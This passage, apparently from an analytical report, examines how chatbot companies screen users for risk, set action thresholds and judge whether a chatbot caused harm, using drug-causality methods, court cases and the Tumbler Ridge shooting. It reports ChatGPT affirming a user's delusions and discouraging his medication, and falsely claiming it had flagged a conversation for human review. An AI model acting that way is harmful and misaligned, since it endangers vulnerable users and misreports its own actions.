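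Printing the base rate at the top of the guide would help, though the experiment with the engineers suggests that a vivid file could still lead people to neglect it. People sometimes use base rates that an experimenter gives them, but according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they are then influenced by irrelevant base rates too.

The reviewer might do better to start from the base rate and adjust it. In the screening example, 12% of flagged users are at risk, which is odds of about 0.135 to 1. Suppose the reviewer finds that a user has given away a treasured possession, and she thinks this is three times as common among flagged users at risk as among other flagged users. The odds become about 0.41 to 1, or 29%. She would have to guess the ratio, because nobody appears to have measured it for chatbot users. But a guess of three is easier for a colleague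 to challenge than a feeling that the file is alarming.

How far a reviewer should move from the base rate depends on how accurate her judgments usually are. Kahneman and Tversky point out that only someone who expects to be infallible can ignore it. The psychiatrists in Jafari's study agreed poorly about potential harm, so most reviewers should stay fairly close to the base rate.

Base rates matter when a particular level of risk triggers an action, such as telephoning a parent. A reviewer who only has to rank files can ignore them, because the user with the most warning signs comes first whether the base rate is 12% or 0.15%.

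### Reported incidents and all conversations

Reported incidents have a much higher base rate than a company's conversations as a whole, because people rarely report a conversation in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 reported incidents involve a user who was truly at risk. The invented screen would flag 54 of those users and, on average, 0.4 of the other 40, so its PPV would be over 99%, compared with 12% across all users. A company that tested its screen only on incident reports would think it had almost eliminated false alarms.

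The reports could also make the sensitivity look too high, because cases that reach a newspaper or a court tend to have the clearest warning signs in the transcript. Users whose danger was hard to see are less likely to be in the collection.

Companies also deliberately test their models on difficult conversations. OpenAI tested an updated version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of its responses met the company's standards. OpenAI chose examples that were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that error rates on these tests, such as the 9% here, do not represent average traffic.

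A reviewer's expectations can shift in the same way. Someone who spends months reading incident reports sees harm in most files and may start to expect it for every user who talks to a chatbot late at night. If she then moves to the queue of automated flags, she needs a different starting estimate of how common harm is. The review form should therefore record whether each file came from a relative, a journalist, a hospital or an automated flag, and the company should calculate a separate base rate for each source.

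In the invented case, the file exists because the man ended up in hospital, so the reviewer can tell that he came to harm without knowing a base rate. But to judge how dangerous his pattern of use was beforehand, she needs to know how many other users talked to the chatbot every night for three weeks about a suspicious belief and came to no harm. She can't learn that from the incident collection, however many similar cases it contains.

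### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

A base rate and a likelihood ratio give the chance that a user is at risk, but they don't determine when to act. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the user is at risk, M the harm that acting would prevent if he is, and F the harm that acting would do if he isn't. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when:

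p > F / (F + M)

Different actions need different thresholds because they do different amounts of good and harm. The ratios below are invented.

| Action | M compared with F | Act if the risk is above | Act after the screen (12%)? | Act after the review (52%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline number | 200 times | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Have a person read the conversation | 50 times | 2% | Yes | Yes |
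| Contact the user's family | 4 times | 20% | No | Yes |

On these figures, a company should show a helpline number as soon as the screen flags a user, but wait for the review before contacting the user's family. Calling the police on a user who isn't dangerous could do even more harm, so the threshold for calling them should be higher.

OpenAI's alerts to parents follow a similar sequence. *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua* (2025), the Indonesian version of OpenAI's announcement of parental controls, describes automated detection followed by a review by a small, specially trained team. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents. The company accepts that it will sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and considers this better than staying silent. In terms of the formula, it judges M to be much larger than F. That is a reasonable value judgment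 when a teenager may be suicidal, but outcome data could not prove it.

F is not zero, though, and some actions may harm the people they are meant to protect. Ni and Yang argue that when a chatbot suddenly stops an emotional conversation and recites a safety message, a distressed user may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help. Their paper is conceptual and its main example is one anonymous post, so it can't show how often this happens. If they are right, abrupt refusals make M smaller and F larger, and both changes raise the threshold. They propose a gentler transition in which the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, explains its limits and offers a choice of next steps. A company that found this response less harmful could use it at a lower level of risk.

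The relative harm of a missed case and a false alarm also determines how sensitive the screen should be. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 70% of the users at risk but correctly clears 99.9% of the others. Per million users, it misses 450 people instead of 150 and raises about 999 false alarms instead of 9,985. The original setting finds 300 more people but raises nearly 9,000 more false alarms, so it's better only if missing one person is at least 30 times as bad as one false alarm. If staff can't read all the flags in time to help, the stricter setting may be better even when missing someone is more than 30 times as bad.

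Companies may discover a badly set threshold only after something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some content got past the company's blocks, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and says the company is adjusting its thresholds. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*, outsiders do not know how often ChatGPT's systems fail to send an alert. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (October 2026) covered a report of such failures.

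Missed cases are hard to count because they are so rare among unflagged users. In the screening example, 150 of the 988,665 unflagged users are at risk, so a reviewer who read the conversations of 10,000 of them at random would expect to find one or two. She would probably find more among users who scored just below the threshold, whom a slightly lower threshold would flag. But that sample would leave out users who gave the screen nothing to detect, and the company would need health records or reports from families to learn about them.

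## Whether the chatbot caused the harm

When a company finds a user who has come to harm, it still has to judge whether the chatbot contributed. Research on predicting violence is little help, because a risk factor can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, people who are becoming manic often sleep less and write more, so a sudden rise in a user's messages might predict a hospital admission even if the chatbot's replies made no difference. Staff can still use that rise to choose which files to read, but a reviewer judging whether the chatbot contributed needs to know why the rise and the admission are linked.

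The HCR-20's relevance ratings come closest to a judgment about causation, but few studies have examined them, and criminal records can't show whether an assessor was right about what caused a person's violence.

Drug safety is a closer comparison. When a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, reviewers at hospitals, drug companies and regulators judge whether the medicine contributed. They often have incomplete files and several possible explanations. They too have argued for decades about scores and expert judgment.

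### Scores and categories for drug reactions

In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues published one of the most widely used scores. A reviewer answers ten questions, and "Don't know" always scores 0. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* (Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues, 2011) lists the questions and their points.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
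| Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused the reaction on its own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
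| Did tests find the drug at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the reaction get worse with a higher dose or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

Totals run from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Gallagher and colleagues point out that nobody has justified the weights or cut-offs, although the score looks actuarial.

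The main alternative is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The reviewer weighs the whole case and chooses one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (awaiting more information) or unassessable. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes the system's guidelines as deliberately non-explicit. The system leaves more to the reviewer than a structured professional judgment (SPJ) guide does, because she doesn't rate each factor separately.

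A score should make it easier for reviewers to agree, and in Naranjo's own study it did. Kappas between pairs of raters were 0.21 to 0.37 without the score and 0.69 to 0.86 with it. But Mouton and colleagues cite two later studies in which reviewers agreed about as well using guided judgment as using the score. When the seven members of Gallagher's team scored 40 suspected reactions in children, their kappa was 0.45. They also found the score too strict. Only 8 of their 280 assessments were "definite", and some reactions that all seven considered definite fell below the threshold.

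Gallagher's team therefore designed a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, which had a kappa of 0.60 on a second set of 40 cases. Mouton and colleagues then tested it in South Africa on 48 suspected reactions. For each case, they randomly assigned two of their four raters to the flowchart and the other two to the WHO-UMC system. Kappa was 0.27 for the flowchart and 0.61 for the WHO-UMC system. As with forensic tools, the designers had reported better results than outsiders could reproduce. The study shows that a fixed procedure doesn't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't establish that judgment is generally more reliable, because the South African raters were already used to guided judgment and had only just learned the flowchart.

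The raters disagreed most about two of the flowchart's questions: how likely it was that an underlying disease had caused the event, and whether there was objective evidence of how the drug had caused it. One pharmacist gave seven of the nine "yes" answers to the second question. Naranjo's original raters had also disagreed most about other possible causes. Language models may have similar trouble. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, a small medical model matched human assessors more than 80% of the time on six of Naranjo's questions, but only 53% to 64% of the time on timing, other causes and objective evidence, all of which a reviewer of chatbot harm would have to assess.

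### An expert panel and a score for liver injury

Liver specialists have compared the two approaches most directly. No test can prove that a drug injured someone's liver, so doctors diagnose these injuries mainly by ruling out other causes. Naranjo's general score is poorly suited to them, and *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis* puts its sensitivity for them at 54%. Specialists more often use the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM), a score from 1993 with seven criteria: when the injury began, its course after the patient stopped the drug, risk factors, other drugs, other causes, the drug's known toxicity and the effect of taking it again.

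*Causality assessment in drug-induced liver injury using a structured expert opinion process* (Rockey, Seeff and colleagues, 2010) compared RUCAM with the method of the US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Causality Assessment* (Hayashi, 2016) describes that method step by step. Three liver specialists from different centres, one of whom has usually seen the patient, receive a short narrative and a standard set of test results. Each independently chooses a category: definite (a likelihood above 95%), highly likely (75% to 95%), probable (50% to 74%), possible (25% to 49%) or unlikely (below 25%). If they disagree, they discuss the case by email and then in a conference call with the network's other specialists. If they still can't agree, the centres vote.

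Rockey and colleagues studied 250 patients with suspected drug-induced liver injury. The expert process classified 78 of the cases as definite, 102 as highly likely, 37 as probable, 25 as possible and 8 as unlikely. Among the 187 patients who had taken only one suspected drug, all three reviewers chose the same category before any discussion for 50 patients (27%) under the expert process and for 34 (19%) with RUCAM's scores sorted into five categories. The correlation between the two methods' results was only 0.42, and RUCAM gave substantially lower likelihoods.

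Rockey and colleagues concluded that the expert process produced higher agreement and higher likelihoods, but that reviewers varied considerably under both methods. They called for a more objective, reliable and reproducible method. Their caution was justified, because the difference in agreement could be due to chance (P = 0.08) and 27% is low agreement for three specialists reading the same file. If each had assigned the five categories at random, in the same proportions as the final classifications, all three would have agreed about 10% of the time. The higher likelihoods do not show that the experts were more accurate, since nobody knew the true cause of any injury.

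Discussion and follow-up seem to make the experts more consistent. Hayashi, who worked on the 2010 study, gives a weighted kappa of 0.23 for the reviewers' independent ratings. When three new reviewers reassessed each of 100 old cases, the panels' final ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.60. The kappa was 0.67 for cases enrolled after April 2009, when the network began waiting six months for follow-up data before judging a case. But reassessment still moved 12% of these newer cases across the 50% line, usually downwards.

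The process is slow, and every case has to end in a decision, so a specialist who expects to lose the vote may give in. But the network does reopen cases. When researchers learned that hepatitis E could explain some of the injuries, the network tested stored blood and lowered the likelihood in a few cases. A chatbot company could likewise revise a finding when a hospital or relative supplies a missing fact.

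Some registries combine numeric scoring with expert judgment. According to *A new framework for advancing in drug‐induced liver injury research*, a European registry scores its cases with RUCAM but follows its expert panel when the two disagree. The forensic studies could test such overrides against later arrests. Liver specialists have no comparable record of true causes, so they can't tell whether the panel's overrides help.

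### A score fitted to the experts

Hayashi, Lucena and colleagues (2022) tried to supply the more objective method in *A revised electronic version of RUCAM for the diagnosis of DILI*. Their revision, RECAM, relies mostly on dates and test results that a computer can score. It adds 4 points if the injury begins 10 to 60 days after the first dose and subtracts 6 if it begins on the first day. The most it adds for any item is 6 points, when the injury returns after the patient takes the drug again.

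Ruling out other causes prevents deductions but earns no points, because the absence of hepatitis is not direct evidence that the drug caused the injury. The score generally drops by 3 points if a key test is missing. Clear evidence of another disease lowers it by 6 and triggers a warning. Under RUCAM, a patient with an obvious viral infection could still receive points for timing.

The researchers compared both scores with expert opinion on 194 American and Spanish cases. Both had an AUC of 0.89 for identifying injuries that experts considered at least probable. RECAM's categories agreed slightly better with the experts' (a weighted kappa of 0.62 against 0.56), but the difference was not statistically significant. RECAM matched the experts on 73% of the cases in their highest category, compared with 54% for RUCAM, and on 65% of those in their lowest, compared with 48%. RUCAM did better on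 the "probable" cases, matching the experts on 68%, compared with 49% for RECAM.

This comparison favours RECAM somewhat, because the researchers chose its cut-offs using the same 194 cases, whereas RUCAM's were already fixed. The high AUCs are also partly circular, because the Spanish experts start from RUCAM's categories when they classify a case. RECAM's AUCs were 0.95 to 0.99 for the Spanish cases but 0.80 to 0.86 for the American ones.

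RECAM is a more sophisticated version of Goldberg's formulas, which imitated psychologists' judgments. The researchers fitted it to experts' opinions about causes rather than to observed causes, so it isn't actuarial. It may apply the experts' reasoning more consistently than they do, but it will reproduce any mistake they share.

The experts also noticed things that RECAM didn't account for. Some patients had waited before seeing a doctor, which made the injury seem to start too late. Others died or had a transplant before their liver could recover, so they couldn't earn points for improving after they stopped the drug. A chatbot score could easily have the same flaw, because a user who has died by suicide can't improve after the conversations stop. A reviewer who copied the drug criteria might therefore score the chatbot's contribution lowest in the most serious cases.

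### Which criteria carry over to chatbots

| Criterion | Evidence in a chatbot case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dated messages, and what relatives noticed before the first conversation | Early illness may have led to the heavy use |
| Improvement on stopping | What happens after the user stops or loses access | Treatment, rest and abstinence from drugs often begin at the same time |
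| Recurrence on restarting | A relapse after the user returns to the chatbot by choice | A deliberate test would be unethical, and the model may have changed |
| Dose | Hours of use, and how strongly the replies affirmed the belief | Heavier use may be a symptom |
| Other causes | Drugs, lost sleep, earlier illness, stress | The chatbot may have contributed to some of them |
| Direct evidence | The transcript | It records the replies but not their effect |

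Timing is easier to establish for chatbot use than for most drugs because every message has a date. The reviewer should date the exposure from the first reply that affirms a delusion, since someone might have used the chatbot for work for two years before that. The order of events can still mislead. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Dose can mislead too, since a user may write 300 messages in a night because he is already manic.

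In drug safety, an injury that returns when a patient restarts a drug is strong evidence that the drug caused it. Danan and Teschke (2019), in *Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method for Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, defend RUCAM partly on the grounds that its developers, who included Danan, validated it on patients whose injury had returned when they took the drug again. Nobody could ethically return a recovering patient to a chatbot that had affirmed his delusions. A reviewer can only record relapses that happen without such a test, and these may also follow another sleepless night or more cannabis.

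Naranjo's questions about placebos and toxic concentrations have no real equivalent for chatbots. Without points for those two questions or for a deliberate restart, a chatbot case could score at most 9, the threshold for "definite", and only if every remaining answer counted against the chatbot.

When a drug is suspected of injuring someone's liver, hepatitis A is normally an alternative explanation. Lost sleep, however, may be one of the ways a chatbot does harm. If a man stays awake because the chatbot keeps replying, and the lack of sleep makes him paranoid, a reviewer who blames sleep instead of the chatbot mistakes part of the chatbot's effect for a separate cause.

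Reviewers of chatbot harm have an advantage over drug reviewers because they can read the transcript. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) read more than a million words of ChatGPT conversations with Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't do this. A transcript is excellent evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but a reviewer shouldn't rely on the chatbot's own account of what it did or why.

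### The criteria applied to the invented case

If the reviewer applies Naranjo's questions to the man who confronted his neighbour and treats the confrontation as the event, the total score is 2, or "possible". The confrontation came after the conversations (+2), and the hospital record confirms it (+1). Cannabis or lack of sleep alone might have caused it (−1). The other answers are "no" or "don't know" and score 0.

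If the reviewer had ruled out other causes, the total would be 5, or "probable", so the category depends on the question that drug reviewers find hardest to agree on. The total also depends on which event is scored. If the event is the belief that the neighbours were spying, nobody knows whether it came after the conversations. Without the 2 points for timing, the total falls to 0, or "doubtful".

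The reviewer would do better to divide the harm into steps and look for facts that distinguish the explanations.

| Step | What would point to the chatbot | What would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The belief began | The chatbot raised the idea of spying first | He had accused neighbours before |
| He lost sleep | He slept normally until the nightly conversations | His insomnia came first |
| He became more certain | His doubts faded after affirming replies | His certainty rose on days when he used cannabis but not the chatbot |
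| He confronted the neighbour | The chatbot suggested it or helped him to plan it | He had decided before he mentioned it, or the neighbour provoked him |

The chatbot could have contributed even if he had only just started using cannabis, because two causes can act together. On the known facts, "cannot tell" is the best rating for the start of the belief, and "possible" is reasonable for the confrontation.

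Data on many users would help more than further thought about a single case. Suppose 30 of 10,000 users who had such conversations were admitted to hospital, compared with 20 of 10,000 otherwise similar users who had not. The conversations would account for 10 of the 30 admissions, or a third. With no other information, a reviewer could put the chance that the conversations caused a particular user's admission at about 33%, which the liver network would call "possible". The chance would reach 50% only if the admission rate were double that of the similar users. These estimates could be too low if the conversations also brought forward admissions that would have happened anyway. In drug safety, UMC's *Clinical assessment* explains that it typically takes more than one report to identify a safety signal, and that the centre assesses a series of reports against the epidemiologist Austin Bradford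 Hill's criteria, which include the strength and consistency of an association.

### What the published cases can show

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a real case that resembles the invented one. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights, talked to ChatGPT at length and came to believe that his brain had been perfected. Doctors detained him in hospital.

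He gave Shah and Morrin a transcript of one long discussion, which began after he took the drugs. The chatbot sometimes told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly affirmed his beliefs. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". It also played down the possibility that he was manic.

Shah and Morrin judge the drugs to be the more likely cause and call the extent of any contribution from the chatbot speculative. We can learn little from his stopping ChatGPT, because the hospital banned it while also giving him olanzapine (an antipsychotic), sleeping tablets and therapy. He later refused olanzapine and still recovered over several weeks, but by then he had also spent time away from the drugs and his sleep had improved.

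The evidence is better for a narrower harm, his refusal of medication. In the emergency department he turned down olanzapine and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him, and the transcript shows the chatbot discouraging him from taking it. Manic patients often refuse medication anyway, and he accepted it once admitted. A reviewer could still reasonably conclude that the chatbot probably contributed to the first refusal, while attributing the mania to the drugs he had already taken.

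The patient later gave the same prompt to a different language model and got a suggestion to speak to a health professional. A company could do this systematically, replaying a user's messages to several models to learn whether the original replies were unusual and avoidable. The comparison wouldn't show how those replies affected the user.

Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, examined 29 judgments from Quebec courts and tribunals about people with AI-related delusions. They divided the cases by whether AI was central to the delusion, for example because the person believed an AI was controlling him. The judgments recorded violence towards others in 12 of the 15 central cases and 8 of the 14 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.26). The judgments directly linked the AI-related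 beliefs to the person's behaviour in 9 of the central cases and 2 of the others (P = 0.01).

The second result follows partly from the definitions. Hudon and Pagé counted AI as central when it explained or justified the person's behaviour, so these cases were bound to contain more links between AI and what the person did. They also didn't measure agreement between coders, and two of their tables give different totals for the same facts, such as 17 and 13 for the number of people who refused treatment.

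More importantly, the study examined what people's delusions were about, not whether they had used chatbots. Someone can believe an AI is commanding them without ever having used one, just as people once believed their televisions were commanding them. An incident reviewer should not treat "the AI made me do it" as evidence that a chatbot contributed to the harm until they have found the conversation.

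Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that as users come to trust a chatbot, they disclose more, and its agreeable or invented replies strengthen an unusual belief, especially when they are isolated or short of sleep. They offer no rating scale, but recommend asking what the person used the chatbot for, how much they trusted it, and whether their use was concentrated in periods of insomnia, intoxication or stress. The answers would be useful in a reviewer's file. But the proposed mechanism is based largely on press accounts and a few clinical reports, so a case that fits it is only weak evidence that the chatbot caused the harm.

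### Clinical contribution and legal causation

A finding of clinical contribution means the chatbot probably made the harm more likely, earlier or worse. A court deciding causation applies its country's legal test to evidence that each side can challenge. It may also have to consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether someone else's actions were the decisive cause.

The specialists who choose among the liver network's categories are giving a medical opinion, but the categories' definitions make it easy to confuse with a legal finding. Hayashi reports that "definite" means "beyond any reasonable doubt" and "highly likely" means that the data are "clear and convincing". American courts use these phrases for standards of proof.

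A 30% chance that the chatbot contributed to a psychosis would normally be too low to win a civil claim that requires proof on the balance of probabilities, but it could be ample reason to change how a model responds to paranoid users. Lawyers should decide whether it amounts to the "reasonable likelihood" of a link that triggers reporting under the EU AI Act. On the review form, the reviewer should therefore give her clinical rating for each step, quote the passages she relied on and list the facts she couldn't establish, without stating whether the company is liable.

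## Who answers for a classification

Even when a rating leaves liability to the lawyers, it can lead to the police visiting a user or a family not being warned, and someone may later want to know who decided and why. A company can answer only if it has a reason that the affected person can contest, a record that an auditor can check, and a named person who made the decision. The affected person may be someone other than the user. In the invented case, the man who confronted his neighbour might object if the company classified him as dangerous, and the neighbour might object if it didn't.

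Forensic psychiatrists work to similar standards because lawyers may cross-examine them. According to the professional guidance summarised in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (Hudon, 2026), an expert should separate verified facts from unverified ones, show how the facts lead to her opinion, and disclose limits such as not having examined the person. An incident reviewer who has read only a transcript should disclose that too.

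A score with published items and weights is easy to check. The man could point out that he had used cannabis once, not on most days, and anyone could recalculate his total. He would find it harder to contest the rule itself, because a statement about how often people with his total come to harm contains nothing about him that he could deny. It may also be unclear who is responsible, because the person who filled in the form used weights chosen by someone who never saw the file.

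Structured professional judgment (SPJ) gives the user more to argue with. If the assessor blames the chatbot for his lost sleep in her formulation, he can reply that he has slept badly for years. The assessor also puts her name to the conclusion. SPJ is harder to audit, though. An auditor can check the facts in the formulation, but two assessors could write equally sensible explanations for "moderate" and "high" from the same facts, and the auditor can't tell whether the written reason is the one that persuaded the assessor.

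A language model that summarises the file can introduce errors into the record under either method. Hudon cites a 2025 study in which 47% of GPT-4's clinical summaries left out at least one relevant item. In a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 2 of 100 summaries contained an invented fact, but 25 had an omission. Both models are now out of date. Still, an omission is hard to notice in a fluent summary, so an auditor should see the original conversation as well as the passages quoted on the review form.

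### Two court rulings on risk scores

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a score whose weights the defendant could not see because the company behind it treated them as a trade secret. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with his results on COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these results when sentencing him to six years in prison.

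Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The court upheld the sentence, partly because he could check the answers that went into the score. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to explain what else supports the sentence. Reports containing the score must also carry warnings, including that the weights are secret, that the score comes from group data, and that some studies have questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

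Loomis could contest the inputs to his risk score but not the formula, which was secret. The court tried to make up for this by holding the judge responsible for the sentence, which works only if a judge can read "high risk" and then set it aside. The problem was the secrecy rather than numeric scoring itself. The VRAG's developers published its items and weights, so a defendant's expert can recalculate the score.

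In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five assessment tools used by Canada's federal prison service, including the VRAG, the Static-99 and the PCL-R. He argued that nobody had shown them to be valid for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held, by seven to two, that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known of the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without doing the research to resolve it.

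The court did not find that the tools were inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners, and it rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. He won because the service had left a credible doubt about the tools unexamined for years. He did not have to prove that they had overstated his risk, which would have been very hard for a single prisoner to prove. The statute doesn't bind chatbot companies, but a company that tested its screen only on English conversations and uses it on Korean ones has a similar problem. Choosing judgment over scoring wouldn't remove that problem, since the court did not exempt the PCL-R, which depends heavily on an assessor's judgment.

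### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation. About a dozen employees discussed her posts, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell anyone outside the company.

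O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary wrote that human reviewers had considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police, but that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home. She killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then killed herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

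In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary explained that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. She wrote that the company had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so it may have begun to loosen them before the shooting. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, in a letter quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

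Five days after the date on Altman's letter, OpenAI published the account of its review process that mentions "structured criteria". Reviewers can dismiss a flagged conversation, escalate it or act on a breach of the rules, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The flexible criteria and expert advice suggest guided judgment more than a fixed cut-off. Users can appeal against OpenAI's enforcement decisions, but the post mentions no way to contest a referral to the police.

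OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. The company also didn't publish how many cases its investigators examined but did not refer. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether 200 referrals is too many or too few.

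OpenAI credits the referrals with disrupting violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, he lacks much of the context he would need to contest how a reviewer read his messages.

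Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to including any particular figures.

### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2026, families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district had brought 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to McIntyre (2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court had ruled on liability by early December. The table lists the main allegations with OpenAI's answers. It also draws on Bond (2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

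| Point in dispute | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the account looked | Investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people | It showed no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided not to tell the police | The global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision | Lehane took no part, and the investigators don't report to him |
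| Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn | ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, and California's therapists must protect people whom their patients threaten | Neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist |
| Whether OpenAI can be liable for the conversations | The company aided and abetted the shooting | The First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot, as it does books and video games |

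The B.C. government (2026) refers to "explicit, flagged threats", but it is a party to the dispute, and the public hasn't yet been able to read the conversations in full. On 3 December a federal judge ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December, with advice about weapons redacted (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She did not rule on fault.

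British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating. OpenAI has asked a court to review the commissioner's demand for certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

*OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the case as an "AI Incident" because ChatGPT's use is "alleged to have directly led to" the shooting. The entry doesn't name anyone responsible for that classification. It includes an AI-generated summary and a notice that the monitor's information doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

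### Thresholds, judgment and hindsight

The case shows the weakness of a rigid threshold. Suppose that 60% of users who are planning an attack mention a target, 60% mention a weapon and 60% mention a time, all independently. A rule that requires all three would catch only 22% of these users, while a rule that requires at least two would catch 65%.

The looser rule also produces more false alarms. If 5% of harmless users whose conversations are flagged mention each of these things, also independently, the strict rule would refer about 13 of every 100,000 such users to the police, and the looser rule would refer 725. These figures are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how strictly it applied its old criteria. But a company that drops a requirement after a tragedy should expect false alarms to rise much faster than true ones. Van Dort warns in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that an unexpected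 visit from the police can itself escalate into serious harm.

Flexible criteria leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. In this case, some employees reportedly thought the posts pointed to real violence, but managers decided otherwise. If that account is right, a better guide for reviewers might have changed nothing, because the people using it couldn't act on their conclusion. The Tyee (2026) published a similar criticism of the new commitments, calling them "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger".

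The managers may have had a defensible reason. Someone who has just read an alarming file may not know how many similar cases ended without harm, and a company needs one standard for all cases. But the public can't assess that reason without knowing who made the decision and what they recorded at the time. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, but his statement doesn't identify who made the decision.

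Knowing that eight people died also makes the decision look easier than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out tend to think that outcome was more likely all along. Hudon lists hindsight bias among the persistent biases in forensic evaluation. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many accounts with similar messages OpenAI reviewed around that time, and how many of those users later hurt anyone. We also can't know what the police would have done with a referral in June 2025, or whether a referral would have prevented an attack eight months later.

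O'Leary's assurance that the new criteria would catch this account has the same problem, because she already knew which account mattered. OpenAI could test the claim by removing the names and dates from the file, mixing it with several hundred others from the same period and giving them all to reviewers who don't recognise it. For the claim to hold, the reviewers would have to refer this file without referring most of the others.

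Hindsight doesn't dispose of the criticism, however. The employees who reportedly wanted to call the police argued for it at the time.

### When a company grades its own harms

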